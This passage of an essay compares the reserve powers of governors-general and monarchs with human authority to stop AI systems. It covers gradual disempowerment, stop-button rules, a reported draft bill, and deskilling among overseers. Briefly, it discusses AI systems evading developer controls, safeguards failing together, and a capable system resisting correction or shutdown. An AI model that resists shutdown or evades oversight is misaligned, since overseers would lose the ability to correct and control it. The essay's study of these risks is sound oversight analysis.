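By then, according to the journalist Paul Kelly, Turnbull had told the attorney-general, Christian Porter, that the governor-general, Sir Peter Cosgrove, would refuse to make Dutton prime minister. The Spectator Australia (2019), which reported Kelly's account, presented this as an alleged attempt to use Cosgrove as a "human shield". Porter later confirmed that he and Turnbull had had a tense exchange. Cosgrove never had to decide whether to appoint Dutton, because the party chose Scott Morrison. Twomey notes that Turnbull then wrote to Cosgrove recommending Morrison, but was careful not to "advise" Cosgrove to appoint him.

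Twomey suggested a middle course in Canberra Daily, in which Cosgrove could have appointed Dutton on condition that he put the legal question to the High Court. This would have avoided a refusal that looked like a favour to Turnbull. Evatt thought Game should also have left the legal question to judges in 1932.

The Canberra Daily columnist says the doubts Turnbull raised won Morrison the job. They may have, since he won by only 45 votes to 40, but members had other reasons to prefer him. If the doubts did decide it, a reserve power influenced who became prime minister even though its holder did nothing in public, and Turnbull, who invoked it, had an interest in the result. This kind of deterrence is less reassuring than the kind Davidson has in mind.

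### What the uses leave out

Histories of the reserve powers mostly cover the occasions when they were used openly, which gives a distorted view of their effects. Suppose that over a century governors-general privately warn ten prime ministers, and eight give way. The other two are dismissed amid public anger. A historian who knows only about the dismissals will conclude that the power always causes a crisis, although it may have prevented eight. But if seven of the eight would have given way without a warning, the warnings changed only one outcome, and the public record would be the same.

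Leaving out cases where the powers went unused can also make them look more effective than they are. A governor-general who doubts that anyone will obey has good reason not to use them, so the attempts historians can study are more likely than average to succeed. Other holders perhaps should have acted but did not, such as Victor Emmanuel, who refused to sign the decree against the Fascists in October 1922. A fair assessment would include the harm from such inaction as well as the harm from dismissals.

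Archives can correct part of this. Twomey has cited a letter the Palace wrote to Campbell in February 1988 about the Queensland crisis. Kerr's letters, which concern the most famous use of the powers, became public only after a lawsuit. Letters from governors-general whose terms were uneventful would be better evidence about deterrence, but few people have a reason to sue for them.

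## What does this record suggest about emergency human authority over AI?

AI researchers worry about another kind of authority that people might keep without using. As AI systems take over more decisions, people may keep the legal right to overrule them but find that it no longer works. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues give the background to this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government, without any AI system seizing power, because machines would become the more competitive choice for almost every job.

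Two papers from 2026 describe how people might keep formal authority over AI after losing real influence. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions come to treat human judgement as a delay to be avoided, and each time they bypass it they become less able to exercise it. People keep their votes and formal authority, but power moves to "optimization processes indifferent to human participation". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also think that formal authority could outlast real influence. They add that delegating decisions does not cause this by itself, since people may still have institutions that can take the decisions back and alternatives to the system.

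The most detailed historical comparison is with Chinese emperors. In 1380 the Hongwu emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was too much for one person, so secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document for the emperor to approve. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that the drafts in effect became the decisions, because approving one with a stroke of the brush was much easier than working out the matter from the start. Niu thinks that AI systems which summarise evidence and draft recommendations put officials in the same position.

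Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024, and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu argues that this is because such governments deal with failures out of public view. But these governments may also have fewer failures, so the figures only weakly support Niu's explanation.

### The comparison with kings

Duvenaud compared people's future with that of monarchs in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in August 2025. He asked how kings who once owned everything became figureheads, and said it would be scary to be the "useless head of state" of a machine economy one did not understand. Kulveit appears to have made a similar point in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical blog post about the paper. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, through a body whose predecessors date from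 about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say over customs duties and could spend the money, but today's king has almost no such power.

Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their powers peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they remembered this. The objection is right about how kings lost their powers, but it has less bearing on whether the remaining powers still work.

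The post argues that presidents and company heads would notice that they were losing control and could use truthful AI advisers to prevent it. It adds that handing decisions to AI could be an improvement if the AI reliably served people's interests. The history of monarchy partly supports this, since few people in Britain want the king to control taxes again. But the king's powers passed to ministers whom voters could remove, and voters have no comparable power over an AI system.

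The crises don't support either side's general claim about formal authority. Whitlam thought Kerr would always follow his advice, but Kerr dismissed him by letter. Ganilau's formal authority over Fiji's army was just as clear, but the soldiers ignored him.

The LessWrong post *meta technicalities safeguarding values in formal systems* proposes something like reserve powers for AI companies. It suggests giving a safety committee a veto, or letting technical staff halt a project by a large majority vote. The post credits King Michael's success in Romania to a formal authority that let the dictator's existing opponents act together. The example is a good one, although Michael had also planned the dictator's arrest with officers and party leaders. In Greece, Constantine's formal authority rallied hardly anyone. The post acknowledges that an office as widely recognised as a monarchy is unlikely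 to form quickly.

### Who could stop an AI system?

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that human overseers can disregard an output or halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

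An American proposal would leave the decision to a court. In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government could block a model only if a judge in Washington decided that it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

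Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would test the models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

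Evatt criticised Game for settling a legal question that a court could have decided, and giving the decision to a judge avoids that problem. Judges can also be quick. In 2013 Tuvalu's chief justice ruled on the day he received the application, though Britain's courts took almost four weeks to end Johnson's prorogation.

The requirement that the threat be imminent is harder to defend. In 1975 Kerr could reasonably have waited until the last moment, because deciding a little late would mainly have left wages unpaid. Deciding late about a biological weapon could kill many people, and nobody could reverse that. But a government with wide discretion might block a model for political reasons, as Christian X dismissed ministers whose policy he disliked. A low threshold for a short pause and a high one for a lasting ban would reduce both dangers.

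In November 2026 Britain's prime minister called for humans always to keep control of AI. Such a principle establishes who should have final authority, but people would still need to be able to use that authority.

### Do people keep skills that they hand to AI?

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious areas, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without the system.

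This was not a randomised experiment. The centres also did about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so tiredness or a different mix of patients may explain some of the fall.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in which 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The experiment measured failure to learn new skills rather than loss of existing ones, but failure to learn may matter more in the long run, because future overseers will learn their jobs while using AI.

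Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator without its usual automation. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. If overseers of AI are like these pilots, their judgment about when to use a stop button will decline before their ability to operate it.

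Governors-general can't practise dismissing a prime minister, but an organisation that relies on AI can practise a shutdown by switching a system off for a day, doing the work without it and finding out what goes wrong.

### What an overseer would need

The crises suggest that someone with emergency power needs independent information, people who will obey, a secure post and a ready replacement for whatever they remove. The public should also be able to judge the decision afterwards. Applying these conditions to AI means extrapolating from a few political cases, but it exposes some weaknesses in the laws.

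Kerr consulted two judges, and Juan Carlos phoned the commanders himself. A regulator who had only an AI system's summary of its own tests would have a weaker basis for a decision than either man. Outside evaluators are a better source, but their independence is doubtful if a company both pays them and chooses whether to hire them again.

The safeguards may also fail together. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that checks which are independent in ordinary institutions start to fail at the same time when a system is far more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on somebody being able to understand what the system is doing. A court or a voter judging a shutdown afterwards would have the same difficulty understanding the system. Rost's argument concerns a hypothetical superintelligence, and it has less force where people can still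 check a system's work.

A power to refuse needs less cooperation than a power to command. This is a reason to prefer AI systems that cannot act until a person approves over those that act until a person orders them to stop. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes his decision as arguably an act of disobedience in a system that favoured protocol and efficiency. It also warns that an arms race rewards speed and makes military operations too complex for people to oversee, which would leave an officer like Petrov less room to intervene.

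Approval can become a formality if people have to give it too often, as the Chinese emperors did. A human veto over AI decisions would therefore probably work best if it covered only a few with very serious consequences.

The person who can stop an AI system often works for the organisation that benefits from it. Niu points out that an operator who wrongly overrides the system takes all the blame, while one who follows it can blame the system. Governors-general have a similar incentive, because ministers answer for whatever a governor-general does on their advice. Kerr's fear of recall made him secretive, but an employee who fears dismissal may do nothing. Legal protection for people who stop a system in good faith would help.

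The public is likely to judge overseers unfairly in hindsight. If someone stops a dangerous system in time, people see the disruption this caused but not the harm it prevented. Reviewers should consider what the overseer knew at the time, so overseers should record their reasons when they act, as Kerr did.

### Where the comparison fails

A governor-general who dismisses a prime minister may be overriding somebody whom an elected house supports. Nobody elected an AI system, so its overseers have much less reason to hold back. They have more reason for restraint if an elected government has decided to use the system and an unelected official wants to switch it off.

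The threat of a shutdown may restrain a company, much as the reserve powers may restrain a prime minister. But researchers want the AI system itself to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, rather than respond to the threat as a politician would. They call this property corrigibility. Rost considers it an open question whether people can build it into a system capable enough to resist.

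In the political crises, people also had hours, and often weeks, to act. When an AI system acts within seconds, people have to set its limits in advance, but nobody can foresee every crisis. Opponents of codifying the reserve powers raised the same problem.

People who shut down an AI system may also have no replacement for it. When Game and Kerr dismissed governments, each had an opposition leader ready to take over. A hospital that switches off an AI system needs staff who can still do the work, and the colonoscopy study suggests they may do it less well than before they used AI.

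Switching to another company's model would help if only one model had failed, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that failures could hit many firms at once. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The nearest equivalent to a caretaker government is a simpler system or a manual service that an organisation keeps in working order. Without one, an overseer would have to choose between a dangerous system and no service, and would probably wait too long to shut the system down.
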